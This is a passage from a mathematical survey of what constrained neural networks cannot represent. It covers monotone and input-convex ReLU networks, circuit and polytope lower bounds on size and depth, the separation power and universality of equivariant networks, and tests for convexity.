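The labels sum to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the network must be wrong by at least 1/4 at one of the points. A second hidden layer solves the problem with a neuron that switches on only when both [x₁ ≥ 1] and [x₂ ≥ 1] are on. Baum proved that one hidden layer of threshold neurons can fit any data set without sign constraints.

### Slopes that must rise together

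As the section on ICNNs explained, ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't approximate the maximum of two numbers because raising one input to such a network never weakens the effect of another. Bakaev and colleagues call this property an *isotonic gradient*. If every coordinate of y is at least as large as the matching coordinate of x, then the function's slope along each coordinate is at least as large at y as at x.

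A weighted sum of the inputs has this property because its slopes are constant. Adding functions with non-negative weights preserves it, and so does applying ReLU, because raising the inputs can switch a neuron on but not off.

With one input, an isotonic gradient is equivalent to convexity, but with two inputs neither property implies the other. The function (x₂ − x₁)² is convex, but its gradient isn't isotonic because its slope in x₁ falls as x₂ rises. The function x₁x₂ has an isotonic gradient but isn't convex.

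The maximum of x₁ and x₂ has slopes (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. Moving from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.9) raises both inputs, but the slope in x₁ drops from 1 to 0. A network with an isotonic gradient can't reproduce this drop. The four-point inequality used in Gammer's example implies that the network's error is at least 1/4 at some corner of the unit square. The plane (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 has a maximum error of exactly 1/4 on the square, so adding hidden neurons again can't reduce the worst-case error below that of a plane.

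A large error at one corner might not matter much in practice, so Bakaev and colleagues also prove that the average error over the unit square exceeds a fixed positive constant (1/2048 in their proof). A very small average error would require the network's slope in x₁ to be close to 1 somewhere in the lower part of the square and close to 0 somewhere above and to the right of that point, but the network's gradient is isotonic, so the slope cannot decrease in that direction.

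They also ask whether monotonicity, convexity and an isotonic gradient are enough for a monotone ReLU network to compute a piecewise linear function exactly. For functions of two inputs without constant terms they are, and two hidden layers suffice. With three inputs they are not. The function

max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

has all three properties, but no ReLU network with non-negative weights computes it. Nobody has yet found a complete description of the functions that these networks can compute.

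### An exponential gap from Boolean circuits

Even when a monotone network can do a task, it may need many more neurons than an unconstrained one. Suppose n data points form a rising chain and all have different labels. Along the chain, a threshold neuron with non-negative weights can switch on but never off again. A first layer of k neurons therefore produces at most k + 1 patterns, so the layer needs at least n − 1 neurons to distinguish all the points. Deep threshold networks without sign constraints can fit n well-separated points using on the order of √n neurons.

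Mikulincer and Reichman prove that the size gap between monotone and unconstrained threshold networks can be exponential. They construct a monotone function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, that an unconstrained threshold network can approximate to any fixed tolerance with polynomially many neurons in d. Every monotone threshold network that stays within 1/2 of the function needs at least exp(d^α) neurons, for some α > 0 that doesn't depend on d.

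The difficulty is known from Boolean circuits, which combine zeros and ones through AND, OR and NOT gates. A function that never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1 can always be computed without NOT gates, but sometimes this takes far more gates. Circuits of polynomial size can decide whether the nodes of a graph can be divided into pairs joined by edges, but Razborov proved in 1985 that without NOT gates, the number of gates needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes.

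In 1988 Tardos widened the gap to exponential, using a function whose value always lies between the size of a graph's largest group of nodes that are all joined to each other and the number of colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours. The d inputs encode which edges are present, and the output is a whole number between 0 and √d.

Mikulincer and Reichman carry Tardos's result over to real inputs in four steps.

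1. **Extend the function to fractions.** Each input becomes the probability that an edge is present, independently of the others. The new function is the expected value of Tardos's function on the resulting random graph. Extra edges never lower Tardos's function, so higher probabilities never lower the expected value. The same method extends the AND of two bits to x₁x₂.
2. **Turn a monotone network into a circuit.** Suppose a monotone threshold network is always less than 1/2 away from the extended function. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the extended function equals Tardos's whole number, so rounding the network's output gives the exact answer. On such inputs, every hidden neuron receives and produces only zeros and ones.
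3. **Replace each neuron by AND and OR gates.** For example, a neuron that switches on when at least two of its three inputs are 1 is an OR of three ANDs, one for each pair. Beimel and Weinreb proved that any threshold neuron with non-negative weights has a replacement of this kind whose size is polynomial in its number of inputs. A small monotone network would therefore give a small circuit without NOT gates, which contradicts Tardos's theorem.
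4. **Build a small unconstrained network.** A randomised algorithm can draw many graphs with the given edge probabilities, compute Tardos's function on each with a small circuit that includes NOT gates, and average the results. After the inputs are rounded to finitely many values, enough draws make a large error so unlikely that one fixed list of random numbers works for every input. Building that list into the network removes the randomness.

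The theorem concerns the worst error anywhere in the input region, so a small monotone network might still be accurate on almost all inputs. The tolerance of 1/2 is also strict when d is large, because Tardos's function can take values up to 100 with 10,000 inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether a similar gap exists for the squared error or for sigmoid activations. They built the function to be hard, so a designer can't infer from the theorem whether an ordinary monotone task will need a large network.

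### Linear programs and spanning trees

Lower bounds on the size of ICNNs come from optimisation problems. Minimising a ReLU ICNN is a linear program, as the section on these networks explained. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, use this connection to show that a problem with no small linear program can't have a small ICNN either.

The theorem covers *maxout* neurons, which output the larger of two weighted sums. ReLU is the special case in which one of the sums is always zero, so a lower bound for maxout ICNNs also holds for ReLU ones. As with ReLU, each neuron becomes two inequalities, so an ICNN with s neurons gives a linear program with at most 2s inequalities.

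One example is maximum-weight matching. The inputs are the values of all possible pairs among n people, and the output is the highest total value of a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. The output is a maximum of linear functions of the inputs, so it is convex. Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem in 1965, but Rothvoß later proved that every linear program for it needs a number of inequalities exponential in n. An ICNN that computes it exactly therefore needs exponentially many neurons.

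Hertrich and Loho extend this result to approximation. If an ICNN never underestimates the best total and overestimates it by at most a fraction ε, its size must be exponential in the smaller of n and 1/ε. High accuracy therefore requires a large ICNN when n is large, but for a fixed error such as 10%, the bound stops growing once n exceeds about ten. The example doesn't prove a size gap between constrained and unconstrained networks, because nobody knows of a small unconstrained network for matching.

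Hertrich and Stargalla (2026), in *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates*, found a natural function with a proven gap. Its inputs are weights on the arrows between n nodes, one of which is the root. Every other node chooses one outgoing arrow so that following the arrows always leads to the root, and the output is the largest total weight of such a choice, called a directed spanning tree. With two nodes a and b besides the root r, the function is

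max(w_ar + w_br, w_ab + w_br, w_ba + w_ar).

For ten nodes, the maximum is taken over 100 million trees. An unconstrained network can still compute it with a number of neurons proportional to n³. The construction starts from an efficient method for computing a related sum over all trees using only addition, multiplication and division, and replaces these operations with maximum, addition and subtraction, respectively.

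An ICNN can't use the subtraction, and Hertrich and Stargalla prove that it needs exponentially many neurons. They show that a small network without subtraction could produce all the trees from a small number of groups, each combining every member of one set of partial solutions with every member of another. These combinations are all valid only if each group contains a tiny share of the trees, so producing all the trees takes a huge number of groups.

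Their bound for circuits is (9/7)ⁿ, ignoring polynomial factors. Translating a network into a circuit can square its size, so the bound for networks is roughly the square root, 1.13ⁿ. The proven gap therefore matters only for fairly large graphs. It also applies only to exact computation, and Hertrich and Stargalla leave approximation open.

A single subtraction at the end would avoid the exponential size. Any ReLU network equals the difference between two monotone networks (see the opening section), and Hertrich and Loho prove that, with maxout neurons, each of the two needs no more neurons than the original. Two monotone networks of size proportional to n³, one subtracted from the other, can therefore compute the best spanning tree. However, the difference between two convex functions need not be convex, so this design no longer guarantees convexity.

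### Why the maximum of n numbers needs n − 1 hidden layers

An unconstrained ReLU network can find the maximum of n numbers like a knockout tournament. It compares the numbers in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on for ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, using one hidden layer per round. An ICNN can't continue past the first round because it can't subtract one hidden value from another. The construction in the section on ICNNs instead brings in one new input at a time, which takes n − 1 hidden layers.

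Bakaev and colleagues prove that no ICNN can do it in fewer, however wide its layers are. Their proof turns functions into shapes. A convex piecewise linear function without constant terms has the form

F(x) = max(v₁·x, …, v_m·x).

The *Newton polytope* of the function max(v₁·x, …, v_m·x) is the smallest convex shape that contains the coefficient vectors v₁, …, v_m. For max(x₁, x₂), this is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a network computes such a function, setting all its biases to zero doesn't change the result, so the proof needs to cover only networks without biases.

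The operations in an ICNN correspond to simple operations on these shapes:

- A weighted sum of the inputs is a single point.
- Multiplying a function by a positive number scales its shape.
- Adding two functions gives the *Minkowski sum* of their shapes, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.
- Applying ReLU takes the larger of the function and zero, so it adds the origin to the shape and fills in everything between.

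For example, x₁ − x₂ corresponds to the point (1, −1). ReLU turns this point into the segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1), and adding x₂ shifts the segment by (0, 1). The result is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which corresponds to max(x₁, x₂).

The shape for the maximum of n numbers is a *simplex* with n corners, which is a segment for two numbers, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Simplices are hard to build as Minkowski sums. A triangle, for example, is only the sum of smaller copies of itself and single points, whereas a square is the sum of two segments. The lower bound follows from this fact.

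1. Suppose an ICNN with k hidden layers builds a simplex with n corners. Its output is a sum of shapes, so one of them must already be a copy of the simplex, possibly scaled or shifted.
2. A ReLU step made this copy by adding the origin to a shape P, which needed at most k − 1 hidden layers. The origin supplied at most one corner, so P already contained the other n − 1. These corners span a face of P, which is itself a simplex.
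3. Reducing every shape in the network to its face in the same direction takes no extra layers. The face of a sum is the sum of the faces, and a ReLU step still does no more than add the origin. An ICNN with k − 1 hidden layers can therefore build a simplex with n − 1 corners.

Repeating this argument removes one corner and one hidden layer each time. After n − 1 repetitions only a point remains, so the original network had at least n − 1 hidden layers.

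Monotone ReLU networks can compute the largest total of any final stretch of a list, or zero if all these totals are negative. The same method gives a depth bound for this function, and for a list of n numbers the network needs exactly n hidden layers. Part of the depth requirement is specific to ReLU, however. Bakaev and colleagues cite work by Valerdi showing that an ICNN with maxout neurons needs only about log₂ n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers.

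### Two hidden layers when subtraction is allowed

In 2021, Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that the knockout tournament is also optimal for unconstrained networks. A construction that computes the maximum of five numbers with only two hidden layers disproved this, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, 2026) extended it to twelve numbers. In October 2026, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues) proved that two hidden layers are enough for any n. Two are also necessary when n is at least three.

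Wang and Sun had already shown that every continuous piecewise linear function is a sum of maxima with positive and negative signs, so every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. Brunck and colleagues gave two proofs, and Claude Opus 5.5 translated one into the proof-checking language Lean.

The proofs use the same shapes as the ICNN bound, but subtraction makes it possible to cut a shape into pieces. If two pieces A and B together form a convex shape, the function of the whole is the function of A plus the function of B, minus the function of their overlap. For instance, cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at 1 gives

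max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x.

Brunck and colleagues build the simplex from pyramids whose bases are *parallelepipeds*, or slanted boxes. A parallelepiped is a Minkowski sum of segments, so one hidden layer can build it, and a second adds the tip of the pyramid. A signed combination of many such pyramids gives the simplex, apart from some lower-dimensional pieces. These involve maxima of fewer numbers, which the network can compute in the same way. An ICNN can also build each pyramid, but it can't subtract one from another.

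Reducing the depth can require a very large width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network for n numbers with about n²/2 neurons in the first hidden layer and a second layer whose width grows faster than exponentially in n. For ten numbers, the network has 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second.

| Network for the maximum of ten numbers | Hidden layers | Neurons | Convex for all allowed weights |
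|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN with direct connections | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Unconstrained tournament with direct connections | 4 | 9 | No |
| Zimmermann's unconstrained network | 2 | about 1.25 trillion | No |

Smaller exact networks with two hidden layers may exist, since Zimmermann's formula only gives a sufficient width. Bakaev and colleagues cite a result by Safran and colleagues that two hidden layers and a number of neurons proportional to n² are enough for approximation. So for this function, the ICNN's guarantee requires extra layers that must run one after another, but no more neurons than the tournament.

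### A depth gap with only three inputs

Bakaev and colleagues show that an ICNN can need many hidden layers even with only three inputs, whereas the bound for the maximum grows with the number of inputs. For every k, they construct a convex function of three inputs that no ICNN with k hidden layers can compute. An ICNN with a number of hidden layers proportional to k² can compute it, and an unconstrained network needs only two.

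Functions of two inputs without constant terms would not show such a gap. Their Newton polytopes are polygons, and every polygon is a Minkowski sum of segments and triangles. An ICNN can build a segment with one hidden layer and a triangle with two, and it can build all the summands in parallel.

In three dimensions, Bakaev and colleagues project a large patch of a flat triangular grid onto a sphere. The projected grid points are the corners of a polytope whose surface consists largely of connected triangles. If this polytope is a Minkowski sum, one of the summands must contain a scaled copy of the whole connected patch, because triangles that share an edge have to shrink by the same factor and this fixes the factor for the entire patch. Addition therefore can't assemble the patch from simpler parts.

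The proof then works backwards from the network's output. Undoing a ReLU step removes at most one corner and affects only the triangles that touch it. Because the network starts from single points, undoing all its steps must destroy the whole patch. If the patch breaks into separate pieces, different parts of the network can handle them in parallel, so breaking it up quickly would save layers.

Separating a large region of a grid with m points requires clearing a boundary of roughly √m points. Removing a corner clears at most that corner and its six neighbours, so the number of hidden layers must grow at least in proportion to √m.

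This bound holds for any number of neurons per layer, but only for exact computation. It does not determine how much depth an ICNN needs to approximate these functions closely, or how many fewer neurons it could use if it had more layers than the minimum.

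## Theorems on what equivariant networks cannot represent

Ravanbakhsh's theorem guarantees that networks with shared weights can approximate every continuous equivariant function, but only if each hidden channel has as many neurons as the group has members. Practical networks use far smaller channels, which can rule out functions that the symmetry allows.

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

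Besides confusing an input with its transformed copies, as every invariant network must, some architectures also give equal outputs for inputs that no transformation in the group relates. The *separation power* of an architecture is its ability to tell inputs apart. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, describe it by the set of pairs that the architecture always confuses:

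ρ = {(x, y) : f(x) = f(y) for every network f with this architecture}.

Each pair (x, y) in ρ limits what the architecture can approximate, because every network gives x and y the same output. If the target is 0 at x and 2 at y, every network errs by at least 1 on one of them, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Networks that classify graphs are a well-known example. A graph consists of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so the network should be invariant to renumbering. Standard graph networks use *message passing*. Every node has a vector, and in each round the network updates it by combining it with the neighbours' vectors, using the same weights at every node. The network then adds up the final vectors to produce one output for the whole graph.

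*Deep Weisfeiler Leman* (2020) gives a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles as the simplest pair of graphs that this kind of procedure confuses. Both have six nodes and six edges, but only the ring is connected, so no renumbering turns one into the other. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours. If all nodes start with the value 1 and each round adds the neighbours' values to a node's own, every node holds 3 after one round and 9 after two, and the sum is 54 for both graphs. Different weights or activations would change these numbers, but all 12 nodes would still hold the same value. The network therefore gives both graphs the same output, so it cannot count triangles. The ring has none and the other graph has two, so the network's count is wrong by at least 1 for one graph or the other.

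The Weisfeiler–Leman test, an algorithm from 1968 for checking whether two graphs are the same, has the same weakness. It starts by giving every node the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. As *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Xu and colleagues showed that some message-passing network distinguishes two graphs exactly when this test does. The test probably distinguishes any two random graphs, according to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021). But it cannot distinguish two graphs that have the same number of nodes if every node in both has the same number of neighbours. Message-passing networks also cannot distinguish some chemically different molecules, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out.

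Networks can distinguish more graphs if they store a value for every list of k nodes instead of for each node, but *Return to Tradition* (2024) notes that the computation needed for the corresponding test grows exponentially with k. Attaching random numbers to the nodes takes less computation and also lets networks distinguish more graphs, but the output then depends on the random draw, so exact invariance is lost.

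Pacini and colleagues work out which design choices affect separation power, meaning which inputs a network can distinguish, when a finite group permutes the entries of every layer and the layers have biases. All continuous non-polynomial activations give the same separation power, and adding channels has no effect. Adding layers of the same type can help, but only up to some depth. Making each channel larger can also help, and with one neuron per group member in each channel, the network distinguishes any two inputs that the symmetry does not relate.

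The filter size of a convolutional network also matters. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, is invariant to cyclic shifts and uses a filter that reads only one input at a time. It cannot distinguish (1, 2, 4) from (2, 1, 4) because both lists contain the same numbers, even though neither is a shift of the other. A filter that reads two neighbouring inputs, such as (1, −2, 0), can distinguish them, because its outputs after ReLU sum to 2 for (1, 2, 4) and 0 for (2, 1, 4).

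### Equal separation power, different reach

In *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks*, Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025) prove that an architecture's separation power does not determine what it can approximate. They define the *universality class* of an architecture as the set of continuous functions that it can approximate to any accuracy on every bounded region, given enough channels. Their main example compares three kinds of network for lists of n numbers whose order doesn't matter. All three have one hidden layer and add up that layer's values at the end.

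In the simplest kind, each hidden neuron takes a single number as input, so the network can approximate the functions of the form f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) and no others. The next kind uses the tied layer aI + b(J − I) from the earlier discussion of permutations, as in PointNet, an architecture for sets of points in space. Its neurons also take the total S = x₁ + … + xₙ as input, so it can approximate sums of the form f(x₁, S) + … + f(xₙ, S). The largest kind has n! neurons per channel and can approximate every continuous invariant function.

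All three can distinguish any two lists that are not reorderings of each other. For example, if 5 occurs more often in one list than in the other, a function f with a narrow peak at 5 gives the two lists different sums. But their universality classes differ, and a few inputs are enough to show this for lists of four numbers.

Any function F of the form f(x₁) + … + f(x₄) satisfies

F(0, 0, 0, 0) + F(1, 1, 0, 0) = 2F(1, 0, 0, 0),

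because both sides equal 6f(0) + 2f(1). For the target S², the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so the simplest network errs by at least 1/2 on one of these lists. The PointNet layer has no difficulty with S², because its neurons can read S directly.

The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ defeats the PointNet layer as well. The lists (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 1) all have the total 4, so any function of the form f(x₁, S) + … + f(x₄, S) satisfies

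F(1, 1, 1, 1) + F(2, 0, 2, 0) = 2F(2, 0, 1, 1).

The product is 1 for the first list and 0 for the others, so the network's error is at least 1/4 on at least one of them. Pacini and colleagues prove the general result for more than three numbers, using derivatives instead of these differences.

| Hidden layer, for four inputs | Functions it can approximate | A function it cannot approximate |
|---|---|---|
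| Each neuron reads one input | f(x₁) + … + f(x₄) | S² |
| PointNet layer | f(x₁, S) + … + f(x₄, S) | x₁x₂x₃x₄ |
| 24 neurons per channel | All continuous invariant functions | None |

For some groups, a single hidden layer can approximate everything its separation power allows even with smaller channels, in which group members share a neuron if they differ only by a member of a subgroup H. The guarantee requires H to be *normal*, meaning that ghg⁻¹ is in H for every h in H and every g in the whole group. Every subgroup of the cyclic shifts is normal, so the designer can choose among several channel sizes. For reorderings of n items, where n is at least five, the condition allows only channels with n!, two or one neurons, which is far too many or too few to be useful.

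### When another layer restores universality

Extra depth can enlarge the class of functions that equivariant networks can approximate. It does not do this for unconstrained networks, though it can reduce the number of neurons they need. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, give conditions under which separation power becomes the only limit on what equivariant networks can approximate. They assume a finite group that permutes the entries of every layer, a continuous non-polynomial activation applied to each entry separately, and as many channels as needed.

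Adding one layer to an invariant network is enough for it to approximate every continuous function that gives equal values to any two inputs that the original network cannot distinguish. This holds for any stack of equivariant layers that ends in an invariant layer. The added layer is an ordinary fully connected layer, placed after an activation on the invariant values. It makes the end of the network an unconstrained network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function of the invariant values.

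The product of four numbers illustrates the difference. If pₖ is the sum of their kth powers, then

x₁x₂x₃x₄ = (p₁⁴ − 6p₁²p₂ + 3p₂² + 8p₁p₃ − 6p₄)/24.

The PointNet layer can supply every term except 3p₂², since p₁ is the total S. For example, p₁²p₂ is the sum of the terms S²xᵢ². The term p₂² requires the network to add up the squares and then square the result, which the extra layer makes possible.

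Equivariant networks need a finer measure because they have several outputs. *Entry-wise separation* records, for each output position, which pairs of inputs always give the same value there. For example, if every neuron in a stack of layers depends only on the entry at its own position, the network computes (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) at any depth. It can distinguish all inputs, since f can leave every number unchanged, but it cannot replace each number with the sum of the others. Ordinary separation power does not reveal this limitation, but entry-wise separation does, because changing x₂ never affects the first output.

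Pacini and colleagues prove universality up to entry-wise separation under either of two conditions:

- The network ends in repeated layers of one type, whose inputs and outputs have the same form and whose allowed settings include leaving the input unchanged. If d and d + 1 such layers give the same entry-wise separation, then d + 1 layers are enough. Some finite d always meets this condition.
- The last layer acts on each position separately, with the same weights at every position that the group can exchange. No minimum depth is then necessary.

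In both cases, the network can approximate every continuous function that, at each position, gives the same output for any two inputs the network cannot distinguish at that position. The second condition recovers Segol and Lipman's earlier theorem that PointNet needs only two hidden layers to approximate every continuous permutation-equivariant function.

These theorems remove only the gap between separation and approximation. Message passing still cannot distinguish the ring from the two triangles, however many rounds it runs. The theorems also do not give the number of channels needed for a given accuracy or guarantee that training will produce suitable weights.

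### The cost of symmetry at a fixed size

In *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, Chen and colleagues fix the number of neurons and compare the lowest errors that different networks can achieve. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, which they call two-layer networks, and define three classes:

1. Unconstrained networks can have any weights.
2. Equivariant networks compute a function that respects the symmetry, but their individual layers need not.
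3. Layerwise-equivariant networks respect the symmetry in every layer.

Each class contains the next, so with the same number of neurons, the lowest possible error cannot fall from one class to the next.

Their example is the function s(a, b) = max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|) from the section on shared weights. Its symmetry group has four members: doing nothing, swapping a and b, changing both signs, and swapping a and b while changing both signs.

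Suppose the network has only one neuron, so that it computes β·max(0, w·x), where x = (a, b). If it is invariant, changing x to −x cannot change its output. But for any x, at least one of max(0, w·x) and max(0, −w·x) is zero, so the output must be zero everywhere. Since s is 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the zero function has an average squared error of 1 if these four inputs are equally likely. An unconstrained neuron can halve this error by breaking the symmetry that s obeys. For example, max(0, a + b) is correct at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gives 0 at the other two.

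### Why kinks come in whole orbits

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases is piecewise linear, and its graph can have kinks only where a neuron switches on or off. Each neuron switches along a straight line through the origin when there are two inputs, and along a flat surface through the origin when there are more.

Symmetry restricts where the kinks can be. If f(g·x) = f(x) for every x, the graph near g·x is a transformed copy of the graph near x, so a kink at x implies a kink at g·x. An invariant function with a kink along one line therefore has kinks along every line to which the group can move it. The function s has kinks along a = 0, b = 0 and a = b. Swapping a and b exchanges the first two lines and leaves a = b in place. Each line requires at least one neuron, so a large orbit of lines requires many neurons even if only the function as a whole has to be equivariant.

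Layerwise equivariance imposes a stricter condition on the neurons themselves. The neurons max(0, a) and max(0, −a) have the same kink line but different weights, and changing the signs of both a and b turns one into the other. A layerwise-equivariant network that contains either must also contain the other, up to rescaling. So s needs six neurons with layerwise equivariance, although it is the sum of just three: max(0, a), max(0, −b) and max(0, b − a).

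Since max(0, z) = (|z| + z)/2, this sum equals (|a| + |b| + |b − a|)/2 + (a − b + (b − a))/2. The second term is zero, so the function is symmetric even though its set of neurons is not.

### How many extra neurons make up for the constraint

Chen and colleagues show that an invariant network needs at most |G| times as many neurons as an unconstrained network to match its accuracy, where |G| is the number of group members. If the target is invariant and the group does not change the distribution of the data, Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem implies that the layerwise-equivariant network that averaging produces is at least as accurate as the unconstrained one.

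In the four-point example, averaging max(0, a + b) over the group gives |a + b|/2. Its error is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the original neuron, and it uses two of the four neurons the bound allows. Doubling the output weights gives |a + b|, which is correct at all four points.

The condition on the data is necessary. If every example were at (1, 0), the neuron max(0, a) would fit s perfectly, but its average over the group would give 1/4 there instead of 1.

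The other bound is the factor of two from the section on shared weights. With twice as many neurons, a layerwise-equivariant network can compute every invariant function that an equivariant one can, for a finite group of any size. The proof averages the equivariant network and merges neurons whose weights point in the same direction. This leaves at most two neurons for each kink line, one for each direction, while the original network needed at least one. Any linear remainder takes at most two more neurons, and Chen and colleagues show that the total is still at most twice the original number. They note that the bound also follows from Agrawal and Ostrowski's *A Classification of G-invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), which classifies invariant networks by how the group permutes their neurons and changes their signs.

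The six-neuron network for s has five free parameters, while three unconstrained neurons have nine, because each neuron in the symmetric network determines its transformed copies. Four neurons form one orbit, with input weights (c₁, c₂), (c₂, c₁) and their negatives, and the other two form a second, with input weights (c₃, −c₃) and (−c₃, c₃). Each orbit has one output weight. Some parameters in both networks are redundant, since doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight does not change the network's output. Removing this redundancy leaves the symmetric network with three free dimensions and the unconstrained one with six.

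Chen and colleagues suggest that such networks should therefore generalise better, but do not test this. The saving also depends on choosing the right orbits in advance. The function |a| + |b| + |a + b| has the same symmetry as s, and three unconstrained neurons can compute it. The five-parameter network cannot, because the function has a kink along a = −b and the network's second orbit can only produce one along a = b.

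### Deep networks

The bound with the factor |G| also holds for deep networks. Chen and colleagues give each of |G| copies of the network a differently transformed input and combine their outputs. Transforming the input then only permutes the copies, so every layer is equivariant. Like averaging, this construction is impractical for large groups.

The doubling proof does not apply directly to deep ReLU networks, because it counts straight kink lines. In a deep network, a later neuron's kink can bend wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off, so one neuron can produce kinks in many directions.

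For some other activations, layerwise equivariance needs no extra neurons at any depth. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* for networks whose function determines their weights, up to harmless changes such as reordering neurons, once inactive or redundant neurons are set aside. Earlier work had shown that the function determines the weights in this sense for tanh and a large family of sigmoid-like activations.

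Suppose the network is invariant and g acts on the input through the matrix A_g. Replacing the first weight matrix W₁ with W₁A_g has the same effect as transforming the input, so it leaves the function unchanged. The old and new weights can therefore differ only by a change that preserves the function for any choice of weights, which for tanh means reordering neurons and flipping signs. This change determines how g acts on the first hidden layer, and the same argument applies to the later layers.

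This argument can fail for ReLU networks. Changing the signs of both inputs to s turns its three neurons into max(0, −a), max(0, b) and max(0, a − b). The new neurons compute the same function as the original three, but reordering and positive rescaling can't turn one set into the other. The underlying identity, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, also lets a deep network pass a signal through a ReLU layer unchanged. The general question remains open for deep ReLU networks, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with skip connections either.

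Even with tanh, requiring the whole function to be equivariant limits what the network can represent. The output of a single tanh neuron without a bias changes sign when its input does, so it can be invariant to that change only if it is always zero.

### Continuous rotations

A bound with the factor |G| is useless for continuous rotations because the group is infinite. By the kink argument, adding ReLU neurons can't solve the problem, because rotating one line through every angle about the origin produces infinitely many lines, and a network has only finitely many neurons.

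Deeper ReLU networks also cannot be invariant to all rotations about the origin unless they are constant. A ReLU network of any depth divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear in each. Rotation invariance makes its output constant along every arc centred at the origin. A linear function that is constant along such arcs has zero slope, so the network is constant in each region and, because it is continuous, constant everywhere.

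Approximate invariance is possible. For example, the sum of twelve ReLU neurons is exactly invariant to 30° turns if their weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 30° apart. As the input turns through intermediate angles, the sum stays within about 3.4% of its maximum. Using more neurons reduces this variation but never removes it.

The section on shared weights showed that an ordinary ReLU layer cannot have hidden values that rotate with the input. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to all continuous activations that act on each entry separately, except those whose graph is a straight line.

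This obstacle comes from the activations, not from rotational symmetry itself. In *On the Universality of Rotation Equivariant Point Cloud Networks* (2020), Dym and Maron prove that Tensor Field Networks and SE(3)-Transformers, whose hidden features rotate with the input, can approximate every continuous function of a point set that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reorderings. They also describe a simpler universal design that needs only low-dimensional filters.

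## Networks that have the property without the pattern

A network whose weights break the sign or tying rules can still be monotone, convex or equivariant. Simple arithmetic on the weights shows whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer is convex, but checking this is hard in general for networks with two.

### Convexity with one hidden layer

A hidden neuron max(0, w·x + b) switches on where x crosses the surface w·x + b = 0. If the neuron has output weight c, crossing the surface adds c·w to the network's gradient. The slope in the direction of w, perpendicular to the surface, therefore changes by c|w|². The slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line, so c can't be negative if the network is convex.

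This argument assumes that no other neuron switches at the same surface. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has an output weight of −1, but it equals x, which is convex. Both its neurons switch at 0, and their effects on the slope cancel. Gagneux and colleagues handle such cases by merging neurons that share a surface. With z = x₁ − x₂, for example,

3·max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = 2·max(0, z) + z.

The right side is an ICNN with one neuron and a direct connection from the input. After all such merging, a network with one hidden layer is convex exactly when it has no negative output weights. An ICNN of the same width can therefore compute every convex function that such a network can.

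The argument also gives a test whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. As Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, the test groups the neurons whose weights and biases are proportional and checks that each group's total contribution is convex.

### A negative weight that does no harm

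Gagneux and colleagues' example with two hidden layers has two neurons in each. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and the rest of the network computes

p = −h₁ + h₂ − 1

q = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

f = max(0, p) + max(0, q).

The weight −1 on h₁ breaks the ICNN rule. But p is positive only if h₂ is greater than 1 + h₁, and q is then greater than 0.5. The neuron for q is therefore active whenever the neuron for p is. If neither is active, f is 0. If only the neuron for q is active, f is q, and if both are, f is p + q, or h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5. In every case f equals the largest of these three expressions:

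f = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5).

At (1, 3), p is 1 and q is 4.5, so f is 5.5, and the last expression also gives 1 + 6 − 1.5 = 5.5. Both h₁ and h₂ are convex in the input, and the new formula has no negative weights on them, so each of the three expressions is convex, and so is their maximum. The formula also shows that f never falls when x₁ or x₂ rises, so the network is monotone.

No ICNN with two hidden layers of two neurons each computes this function. Gagneux and colleagues prove this by using the function's kinks to work out what the weights would have to be. One kink runs along x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative and continues along x₂ = x₁ + 1 where x₁ is positive. Only a second-layer neuron can produce a kink that bends, so in the main case of the proof one such neuron's total is a multiple of x₂ − 1 on the left and of x₂ − x₁ − 1 on the right.

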